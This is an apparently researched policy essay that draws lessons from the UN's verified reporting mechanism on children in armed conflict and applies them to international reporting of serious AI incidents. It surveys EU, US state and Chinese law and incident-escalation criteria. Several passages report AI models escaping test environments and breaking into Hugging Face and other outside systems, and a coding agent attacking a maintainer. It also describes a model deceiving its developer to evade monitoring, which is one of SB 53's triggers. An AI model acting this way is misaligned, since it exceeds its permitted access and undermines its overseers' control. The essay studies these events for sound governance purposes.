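# Designing a verified international reporting system for serious AI harms: lessons from the UN mechanism on children and armed conflict

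## How the UN verifies and names those who harm children in war

The United Nations uses its Monitoring and Reporting Mechanism to gather and check information about serious harm to children in armed conflict. UN staff and partner organisations collect reports in the countries where the fighting takes place. The UN Secretary-General publishes the verified results every year, with an annex that names the armed forces and armed groups responsible. Watchlist (2026), a non-governmental organisation, calls this annex the "list of shame". A named party can get off the list, normally by signing an action plan with the UN and then stopping the violations. An action plan is a written, time-bound agreement to end and prevent them. The list in the United Nations' *Children and armed conflict* (2026) has 76 entries. Nine are state forces, including the Russian, Israeli and Myanmar militaries. The rest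 are non-state groups, such as the Taliban and Al-Shabaab. A few groups appear under more than one country.

The Security Council has given nobody a comparable mandate for serious AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to severe harm. Anyone designing an international reporting system for them has to borrow from other fields, and the UN has run its mechanism on children and armed conflict for two decades.

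### From a study to a list to a mechanism

In 1996 Graça Machel, a former education minister of Mozambique, completed a UN study of how armed conflict affects children. She warned that children were no longer bystanders to war but its targets. The General Assembly responded that December by creating the post of Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict, and from 1999 the Security Council treated the subject as a matter of international peace and security. According to the guidelines in the United Nations' *Monitoring and Reporting Mechanism on Grave Violations against Children* (2014), the Council was involved because it can apply pressure through sanctions, which child protection agencies cannot do.

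The UN was naming armies and militias for several years before it had a standard system for checking what they had done. In resolution 1379 (2001), the Security Council asked the Secretary-General to attach to the annual report a list of parties that recruit or use children, at first only in conflicts on the Council's agenda. In 2004 it asked for a plan for a "monitoring, reporting and compliance mechanism" (the word "compliance" was dropped in practice), and in resolution 1612 (2005) it endorsed the Secretary-General's proposal.

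### The six grave violations

The mechanism covers six kinds of harm, which the UN calls grave violations. Committing any of five of them can now put a party on the list. The definitions below condense those in the United Nations' *MRM Field Manual* (2014). The dates come from *Children and Armed Conflict* (2017), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation that tracks the Council's work.

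| Grave violation | What it covers | Ground for listing since |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment or use of children | Enlisting children, by force or not, and using them in any role, including as cooks, porters or messengers | 2002 |
| Killing or maiming | Death or serious permanent injury from any action in the conflict, including crossfire and landmines | 2009 |
| Rape and other sexual violence | Rape, attempted rape, sexual slavery, forced marriage and other sexual acts | 2009 |
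| Attacks on schools or hospitals | Total or partial destruction, and other interference such as shelling or occupation | 2011 |
| Abduction | Unlawful seizure of a child, temporary or permanent, for any form of exploitation | 2015 |
| Denial of humanitarian access | Deliberately blocking aid that children need to survive, or seriously impeding aid workers | Not a ground for listing |

The last row shows an odd gap, which is that a party cannot be listed for denying humanitarian access, even though the United Nations verified 8,322 such incidents in 2025, more than any other violation except killing and maiming. Monitors still record these incidents because once the mechanism is running in a country, it covers all six violations by every party to the conflict, even if a single militia's recruitment of children triggered it. One event can also count as two violations. For example, if a militia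 recruits a child by force, that counts as both an abduction and a recruitment.

The United Nations guidelines acknowledge that war harms children in ways other than the six violations. The UN judged these six especially egregious, but task forces may also look into other harms where the local situation calls for it.

### What happens to one report

Suppose a nurse in a district hospital treats a fourteen-year-old boy who says a militia took him from his village and made him carry ammunition. The nurse tells a contact at a children's charity, which alerts the UN.

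Almost anybody can raise an alert. The United Nations field manual mentions families, hospitals, peacekeepers, journalists and UN drivers. Government departments and armed groups can also raise alerts, including about each other, but they are not allowed to do the monitoring or checking.

The country task force does that work. Its co-chairs are the most senior UN official in the country and the local representative of UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Other UN bodies are members, and the co-chairs can invite charities or an independent national ombudsman if they are neutral between the warring parties. Some charities prefer to pass on information without a formal seat, because open involvement could put their staff at risk. Governments have no seat, but the co-chairs meet ministries in a separate forum. Resolution 1612 refers to working with the "participation of and in cooperation with"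 national governments, which the UN interprets as requiring governments to let monitors in and protect witnesses, not as giving them a right to approve the findings.

A trained monitor then interviews the boy. If another organisation has already done so, the monitor should ask for its account first, to spare him from telling the story again. The task force decides whether the information meets the UN's verification standard, which in its simplest form requires a credible first-hand account that the task force has reviewed. Credible information that falls short can still go into a report as "alleged". The organisation that interviewed the boy does not have to share his name. The task force needs his age and sex, the place and date, what happened, and which force did it.

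The information can be used locally first, before UN headquarters in New York acts on it. Someone should refer the boy to care, and UN officials in the country can press the militia to release any other children it holds.

Meanwhile, the task force sends its findings to the Special Representative's office at UN headquarters. According to the UN's outline of the mechanism, that office has no staff in the field, so it compiles, questions and edits the findings, and may ask the task force for clarification. The Secretary-General's office makes the final edits to the country reports and can change the text based on its own sources. The annual report then counts the boy's case as part of a total. For Nigeria in 2025, for example, the United Nations attributed 604 cases of recruitment and use to one Islamist group, 274 to another and 49 to the Nigerian security forces.

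The annual report is the best known of several documents that reach the Council. A public report on each listed country goes into more detail, within a limit of 8,500 words. A confidential quarterly note is supposed to give early warning, but it had become slow by 2017, when Security Council Report found that Council members often received it as much as six months after the period it described.

The UN would list the militia only for a pattern of violations, so the boy's case alone would not be enough. The list has two parts. The first covers countries on the Security Council's formal agenda, and a listing there automatically starts the formal mechanism. The second covers other countries, where the UN consults the government before setting up the mechanism. The UN does not need any government's permission to monitor, though, because it treats human rights monitoring as part of its core mandate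 everywhere.

The country reports go last to the Council's Working Group on Children and Armed Conflict, which includes all fifteen Council members and decides by consensus. The group reviews the reports and publishes conclusions, which may ask donors for money, call on a party to act, or recommend changes to a peacekeeping mission's mandate. It can also forward information to the Council's sanctions committees or to the International Criminal Court, but it does not impose sanctions itself. Several political decisions therefore lie between the boy's account to the monitor and any penalty for the militia, and any of them can stall. Security Council Report's *Children and Armed Conflict* (2026) records that Council members took until 29 May 2025 to agree on a chair, and that the group adopted conclusions on only one country that year, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By June 2026 it again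 had no chair, and three published country reports were waiting for review.

### Why it is not a court

This process does not establish anyone's guilt. A criminal conviction requires a different standard of proof and usually evidence of intent, and the United Nations field manual puts both outside the mechanism's purpose. Monitors are supposed to tell witnesses that a statement will not necessarily lead to a prosecution, though prosecutors can read the public reports and open their own investigations. The Secretary-General also avoids ruling on whether a situation legally counts as an armed conflict, so the annual report can cover places such as Haiti, where the listed parties are gangs.

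This keeps the mechanism practical but leaves room for dispute about what it counts. When the Council debated the annual report in June 2026, the United States representative argued that "the incidental killing of civilians by State armed forces" is not a grave violation, according to the UN meeting summary *‘Children Are Not Expendable’, UN Officials Stress* (2026). The United States had announced its withdrawal from the Special Representative's office earlier that year.

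The American position on the definition looks weak, because the field manual counts any action in the conflict that results in a child's death, including crossfire. Other parts of the manual give the position more support. They describe all six violations as breaches of international norms and require a pattern "in contravention to applicable international law" before the UN lists a party. An attack can kill children without being unlawful, so the UN's count can include deaths from lawful attacks even though its listing criteria require unlawful conduct, and critics can always point to that difference. In the same debate, Israel's representative complained instead that the standards behind the figures for Israel rarely get the scrutiny applied elsewhere.

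### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The UN documents do not compare the mechanism with AI incident reporting, so the comparison is an inference from how the mechanism works. The mechanism is attractive to a designer because it combines a verified record of events, a public list of those responsible, and a negotiated way off that list, which usually exist separately. Each makes up for a weakness in the others. A company or an army can dismiss an unverified accusation, and even a careful record puts little pressure on anyone if it names no one. A party that has been named also has less reason to cooperate if it cannot get off the list. The UN's experience offers some evidence for this last point. Security Council Report found that a number of parties had been willing to carry out reforms to get off the list, though it added that this happened when the political conditions were right.

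The differences are large, however, and the most basic is that AI harms are often accidents. A commander recruits boys deliberately, but when a hospital's software recommends the wrong dose, neither the hospital nor the firm that wrote the software meant to poison anyone. The UN's definition of killing is a partial precedent because it includes deaths from crossfire and landmines. But most of the six violations describe deliberate acts, and "perpetrator" is a poor word for a failed product. A reporting system that treated every accident as an offence would also give companies a good reason not to disclose them.

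The UN mechanism monitors armed forces and organised armed groups, and generally does not cover crimes by civilians. In AI the actors are mostly companies, and one incident may involve both a developer, which built the system, and a deployer, which put it to use. The mechanism is far from dealing with either, as its treatment of AI in war shows. In its 2026 annual report, the United Nations warned that armed forces are building AI into their targeting, with reports of AI-supported target selection adding to worries about errors from poor data. If a strike on a target selected with AI support kills a child, the mechanism attributes the death to the force that carried out the strike and does not list the software supplier. Technology companies appear in the report as recipients of advice, with the Secretary-General calling on them to stop armed groups from using their platforms to recruit children.

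Companies are in some ways easier to monitor than militias because they have addresses, regulators and customers who read the news. They are also harder to monitor because they hold the evidence. A UN monitor can work from a child's account, hospital records, scars, shell casings and photographs, without needing anything from the militia. Evidence about an AI incident is more likely to consist of usage logs, test results and the exact version of the model that was running, all of it on a company's servers. The injured person may not even know that an AI system was involved. The UN lets the accused party raise an alert but take no part in the monitoring. This is a good rule, but a reporting system for AI harms could copy it only if somebody also had the power to obtain company records.

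An AI reporting body would start without a Security Council mandate, and so without the Council's power behind it. According to the United Nations field manual, the Council's attention and its ultimate power to compel compliance are a prime motivator for many warring parties to cooperate. The loss may be smaller than it looks, given how little the Working Group has managed lately, but a threat can be useful even when the Council seldom carries it out. The closest the Council has come to such a mandate is a resolution of 19 October 2026 on digital technology and children in conflict, which Greece drafted and all fifteen members supported, as Wang reported in *安理会全票通过防范数字技术侵害冲突中儿童的决议* (2026). It urges states to get digital platforms to reduce the risks to children and to set up safe channels for reporting abuse. It is still about children in war, and it addresses governments, leaving them to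 deal with the companies.

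## What AI companies must already report, and who checks it

The European Union, California and China already require AI companies to report serious harm or illegal use, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The company reports on its own product, and no law requires anyone outside the company to confirm the report. Under the UN mechanism, by contrast, the accused party takes no part in the checking.

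The table summarizes the five main duties as of December 2026. EU and Chinese law call the company that offers a system or model, usually its developer, the "provider".

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the EU AI Office for some systems | Nothing required | The developer investigates; the authority can inspect |
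| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Nothing required | The AI Office can demand information and evaluate the model |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Nobody has to |
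| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | California's definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report | Nobody has to |
| China, generative AI measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Illegal content or illegal use | No fixed period | The competent authorities | Nothing required | The authorities can inspect |

### Europe's broadest duty has barely started

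Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, policing or running the electricity grid, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a lift or medical device. The developer must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must warn the authorities before altering the system in any way that could spoil a later analysis of the causes. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, the duty passes to the deployer if the developer cannot be reached, for instance because it has not answered within 24 hours.

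Published sources give different start dates for the reporting duty in Article 73. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date. The amendments postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, and the main requirements for those systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. They do not postpone Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates for the reporting duty in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

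The Latvian reading looks right in practice, because a duty on developers of high-risk systems has little effect until the rules that decide which systems are high-risk apply. Article 111 of the amended Act supports this reading and makes the gap longer than the dates suggest. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the Act covers its developer only if someone later changes the design significantly. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2026, leave it unchanged, and still be using it in 2030 without the tool's developer ever owing a report under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

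Some harms will never be reported under Article 73. If a hospital's dosing software counts as a medical device, the AI Act requires its developer to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and a patient's injury is reported under medical device law instead. Makers of connected products must report severe security incidents through another channel from 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Anyone counting AI harms in Europe would have to combine several sets of records that officials built for other purposes.

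The Act also requires the Commission to give companies guidance on what to report. The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft for missing harm that builds up over many small steps. Its example is a cyberattack in which a state-linked group split the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to Anthropic's Claude, so that no single event would clearly have required a report.

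### The duty that already works, and its first test

A second EU duty, under Article 55, has been in force since August 2025. It requires developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

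Article 55 sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal.

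In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One weakness is that the Act's definition requires actual harm, so it would be hard to apply to an agent that escapes but damages nothing.

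In August the Commission used its new enforcement powers for the first time. It demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This was four months after the first disclosures, so the companies' own reports had probably not made the number of incidents clear. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies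 as probes loom*.

This is the closest any AI reporting law has come to verification. It started after the incidents had made headlines worldwide, so it reveals little about what would happen to a report of an incident that was not already public.

### California, New York and China

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which the law defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four events that count as a critical safety incident:

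- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

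The last of these applies even if nobody is hurt. The other three require injury or catastrophic harm, so the Hugging Face breach is hard to place on the list. Arnold and Llerena took that breach as evidence that the United States needs better rules on sharing information.

SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which brings the state a little closer to the UN's openness about who can report. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without names. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require anyone to check whether a report is accurate or complete.

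An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but sets a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identified China and the EU as the only two jurisdictions with incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating or spreading it, correct the model and tell the authorities. The company must also report users who break the law with its service. The authorities may inspect the service, and the company must then explain its training data and algorithms. These inspection powers are stronger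 than California's, but the reporting duty depends on illegality rather than harm. It could therefore miss dangerous medical advice that breaks no law, while covering banned political content that injures no one.

### What a search of twenty jurisdictions found

Most countries have no frontier model developer to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what such places have written into law or guidance. Its sample includes the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

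Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and did not use news reports or summaries. They read laws, guidelines, strategies and unpassed bills section by section. A section counted as incident reporting if it created a duty to notify someone and at least one of the harms that triggered the duty was on a list drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The list includes death, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before recording that a jurisdiction had no incident reporting, the researchers had to examine every type of official source and put the results to an outside expert.

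The study produced 105 records on serious incident reporting, of which 27 were operative provisions and 78 were confirmed absences. The absences appear to be individual laws and policy documents that contain no reporting duty, not countries, since the study covers only twenty jurisdictions. Ten of these jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, while France and Germany rely on EU law.

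The 27 provisions counted as operative also include recommendations, and six contain only a promise to build or empower a reporting system that does not work yet. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs someone to report to, a defined trigger, a deadline and a penalty for not reporting. Nineteen of the 27 have no stated consequence, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are in the EU, and the third is a Brazilian rule for the courts' own use of generative AI, which sets a 72-hour deadline.

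The researchers found no developer outside the EU with a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. They counted three such duties inside the EU, but two concern high-risk systems and so depend on the disputed starting date. If the Latvian reading is correct, the only duty that applies in December 2026 is Article 55, which covers a handful of very large models.

Several countries have added AI to older reporting channels. India's cyber agency asks for reports of AI-assisted attacks within six hours. South Korea's national AI law creates no channel for reporting incidents, but voluntary guidelines ask financial firms to report them. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority asks firms to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake makes them suspicious. These channels are quick to set up because the regulator already knows the firms, but each keeps its original criteria for what must be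 reported. An incident in which an AI system harms someone may therefore meet none of these criteria if it doesn't leak personal data, interrupt a service or move suspicious money.

India's lack of a penalty is deliberate. Its guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents in which reporting carries no threat of punishment, on the theory that companies will disclose more. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that gives this reason for having no penalty.

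The mapping shows what the documents require, but not whether anyone files or reads the reports. Its sample is not globally representative. The researchers used AI to help extract the provisions and translate Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean texts, with checks. The search did not cover near misses, but the team noticed that no document imposes a binding duty to report them. The EU's Code comes close, but it lets the developer judge whether a near miss matters enough to report. Under the Korean guidelines, firms should report as soon as they are concerned that an incident may occur.

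### Voluntary reports and counts from the news

Companies and researchers can also use several voluntary schemes. These are often mentioned together, though they collect quite different things.

In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It lists 29 criteria for what a good report should record, such as the kind of harm, its severity and the system involved. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as intended to be a global benchmark. The framework doesn't require anyone to report incidents or provide a count of them, but governments' records would become easier to compare if they adopted it.

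Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs, companies fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers. The answers are the companies' own accounts of their practices, including how they test their models, and do not provide a record of what went wrong.

Two public collections record AI-related events. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers reports of AI-related harm from reputable news outlets. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which its organisers encourage with a leaderboard. The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event", so it includes near misses that the EU's definition leaves out. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited by Schwab and colleagues.

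The 55% rise probably reflects a real increase in incidents, since far more people use AI than before. It could also come from journalists paying more attention or a few volunteers submitting more reports. The count depends on what someone chose to write about, and a wrongly refused loan in a small town is unlikely to make the news. It also depends on whether the same failure in many places counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. In the UN's terms, most of these entries would be alleged, not verified, because nobody has interviewed the people affected or obtained the company's records.

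Unverified counts are still useful because they can reveal harms that companies missed, which a journalist or an angry customer may be the first to notice. Companies miss a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of incidents. But these databases cannot show that AI harm rose by a given percentage, or that one company's products cause more harm than another's.

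### Outside auditors by the end of December

The newest commitments come from the White House. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

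The schedule is awkward because the auditors are due a month before the standards. Companies will also hire the auditors who check them, as they do for financial audits. An audit of internal controls could still help with incident reporting if it tested whether a company has a working process for detecting and reporting harm. No AI reporting law requires such a test. But the deadlines Reuters reported do not cover reporting incidents to a government or checking individual cases, and the commitments are voluntary, so a company could abandon them without breaking the law.

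### Who can check a report, and who passes it on

The EU comes closest to independent verification because its officials can examine the evidence themselves. National authorities can demand full access to the documents and the training and test data behind a high-risk system, and to its source code when other methods have failed. If they cannot proceed because they lack information about an underlying general-purpose model, they can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The AI Office can also inspect companies on site when it supervises their systems. These powers would solve much of the problem of AI evidence being held on company servers, but officials choose when to use them. An authority that receives a report under Article 73 must take appropriate measures within seven days, but it does not have to establish independently what happened.

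The AI Office has begun to hire outside expertise. Schwab and colleagues note that it has contracted METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to help assess the risk of losing control of a model. Other governments have mostly set up institutes that can test models but cannot compel anyone. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the mapping with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three advocacy groups, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that even the EU's most demanding rules rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

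Sharing across borders is weaker still. Inside the EU, national authorities must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, and the AI Office must pass the reports it receives on high-risk systems to the country where the developer or its representative is based. This cross-border channel will be largely unused until the high-risk rules apply. California may forward reports to the federal government, but its law doesn't provide for sharing them with other countries. If the same model failed in Lyon and Los Angeles, its developer might have to report twice, and neither government would have to tell the other.

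Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample requires one actor to report on what it controls. A fault that appears in several companies' models, or harms the same group of people through several products, would reach regulators as separate cases, if it reached them at all. No law in the sample creates a body to combine these cases.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, has broadly similar findings from a different sample. It used public information up to 31 August 2026 to rate 24 countries. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that the exchange of risk information between countries was one of the clearest gaps. Like the mapping, the study excludes military AI. The EU's Act does not apply to systems built only for military use either,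 so the supplier of a purely military targeting system would not have to report under the Act, even if a strike killed a child.

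## Deciding which AI harms to report

An international reporting system for AI needs a rule about which events to include. The rule should exclude minor errors, such as a chatbot giving someone a bad recipe, so that they don't take up the staff's time. It should still include events like the Hugging Face breach, in which AI models broke into another company's infrastructure, even though nobody was injured.

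### Six violations, one of them hard to define

The UN keeps its scope manageable by monitoring a closed list of six violations. Its field manual briefly defines each one, so monitors do not have to debate whether a new kind of harm is grave enough. All six also require a victim under 18 and an act connected to an armed conflict. If a militia changes its name or splits, monitors keep following it or its new factions. A reporting system for AI harms would need a similar rule for a model that its developer renames or sells.

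Task forces have also reported on harms outside the list. They have covered the detention of children accused of belonging to armed groups, because it is closely related to recruitment, and families who fled for fear that a militia would take their children. The UN uses this information mainly inside the country, and its reports to the Security Council still focus on the six violations. A new harm can therefore get some attention without the Council having to agree on a seventh violation.

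The category of killing and maiming has a fairly clear boundary because it depends on the result, so the monitor does not need to know what the soldier intended. Maiming requires a permanent injury, so a broken arm that heals would normally not count.

Denial of humanitarian access is much harder to identify. The manual's definition includes "significant impediments" to reaching children, but a three-hour wait for an aid convoy at a checkpoint may or may not be justified. The UN had verified more than 30,000 of these incidents by the end of 2024, but it did not publish a detailed guide to identifying them until May 2025, the 74-page *Denial of Humanitarian Access to Children* (2025).

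Under this guidance, an incident must be linked to a conflict, be committed by a party to it, and have a severe impact on children and their survival. It must also deny or significantly obstruct aid, not just delay it. Refusing to let aid through, or inventing paperwork to stop it, is a denial, while bad weather and standard security checks cause delays. A delay counts only if it has life-threatening consequences for children. If a child dies because soldiers will not let an ambulance through a checkpoint, the UN records two violations.

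Two parts of the test are still awkward. The manual defines denial as "intentional", but according to a footnote in the newer guidance, intent does not decide whether an incident counts, because monitors can rarely be certain of it. Under the guidance, the party's behavior also matters. If soldiers negotiate and quickly clear the road, the incident looks more like a delay. This makes sense for diplomats who want the road open, but the same stopped convoy could count or not depending on what the soldiers did next. A reporting system for AI harms should not copy the rule about behavior, or a company could keep harms out of the record by responding politely to complaints.

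The United Nations' companion note, *Denial of humanitarian access*, explains that aid agencies define access more broadly than the UN mechanism does. Another organization may therefore count a delay that the UN mechanism does not.

### Eight questions for an AI incident

The most detailed attempt at a comparable rule for AI comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their aim was to decide which incidents need an international response. They began with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight. An official would go through them roughly in this order:

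1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the official of this?
2. Does existing law exclude the event, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it "severe" (level 4) or "catastrophic" (level 5)?
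6. Does containing the harm require countries to coordinate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If this was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The official then escalates the incident, sends an alert or discards it. Escalation is for incidents that require countries to coordinate, while an alert is for sharing information or offering help. If the answer to the third question is yes, the official escalates the incident at once, even if nobody has been hurt. This is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. The official escalates most other incidents only if they both cause severe harm and spread across borders. Near misses with wider implications lead to an alert.

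The team tested the questions on ten documented incidents. For each one, they asked which question would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then altered some of the facts to see whether the result changed.

Five incidents led to escalation: a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations, one of which planted disinformation for AI models to learn from. Two others led to alerts. In one, researchers found an exposed database containing about 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

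The team discarded the remaining three. One was an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's involvement was unconfirmed. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, which the second question excludes. In the third, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The team treated AI in that case as a possible way of detecting the danger rather than a cause of it.

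Ten incidents are too few to establish that the questions work, and nobody independent had decided the right answers beforehand. The deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated because of their combined severity, although each scored level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none. The scale has no method for adding up these scores, so the assessors must have relied on their own judgement, and a different team might have sent only an alert. The tests are more useful for finding where definitions fail.

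### Causes, numbers and linked events

A rule limiting reports to malfunctions, as in much of product safety, could be hard to apply because nobody may know at first whether a hospital's software failed, someone hacked it, or an agent ignored its instructions. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their questions for this reason. The OECD's definitions, which Perset and Aranda (2024) set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, also include deliberate misuse. The case for covering only malfunctions is that developers can fix them but have less control over customers who commit crimes, which the police already handle.

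The system should accept all three kinds of event and record the suspected cause separately, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. It should exclude events to which AI contributed very little, such as a fraud in which the fraudster used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email.

Companies can check numerical thresholds, but high ones exclude a great deal of harm. California's law sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules for financial firms use lower figures across several measures, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption, or two affected member states. The UN takes a simpler approach. It records the death of even one child and requires a pattern only before it names a party. A reporting system for AI harms could likewise record a single death and use numerical thresholds to decide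 how urgently and how widely to respond.

Numbers also depend on what counts as one event. At its peak, Grok's image feature produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and an assessor who looked at each image separately would have missed the scale of the harm. EU financial firms must add together computer failures with the same root cause. But doing this for AI would require somebody to decide what "the same cause" is, and careless grouping could turn unrelated complaints into a scandal.

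The breaches of summer 2026 illustrate the difficulty. In the Hugging Face case, the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's report prompted a review at Anthropic, which found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The technical faults differed, but in each case the model was capable enough to exploit the opening it found. A sensible system would record each event separately and link the records, so that readers could count the events individually or as a group.

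### Slow harms and military uses

Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused any of these problems, and many of these people would have been ill anyway. But if ChatGPT caused even a small share of them, the harm is large. A reporting system built around incidents would have to either treat that harm as a permanent emergency or ignore it.

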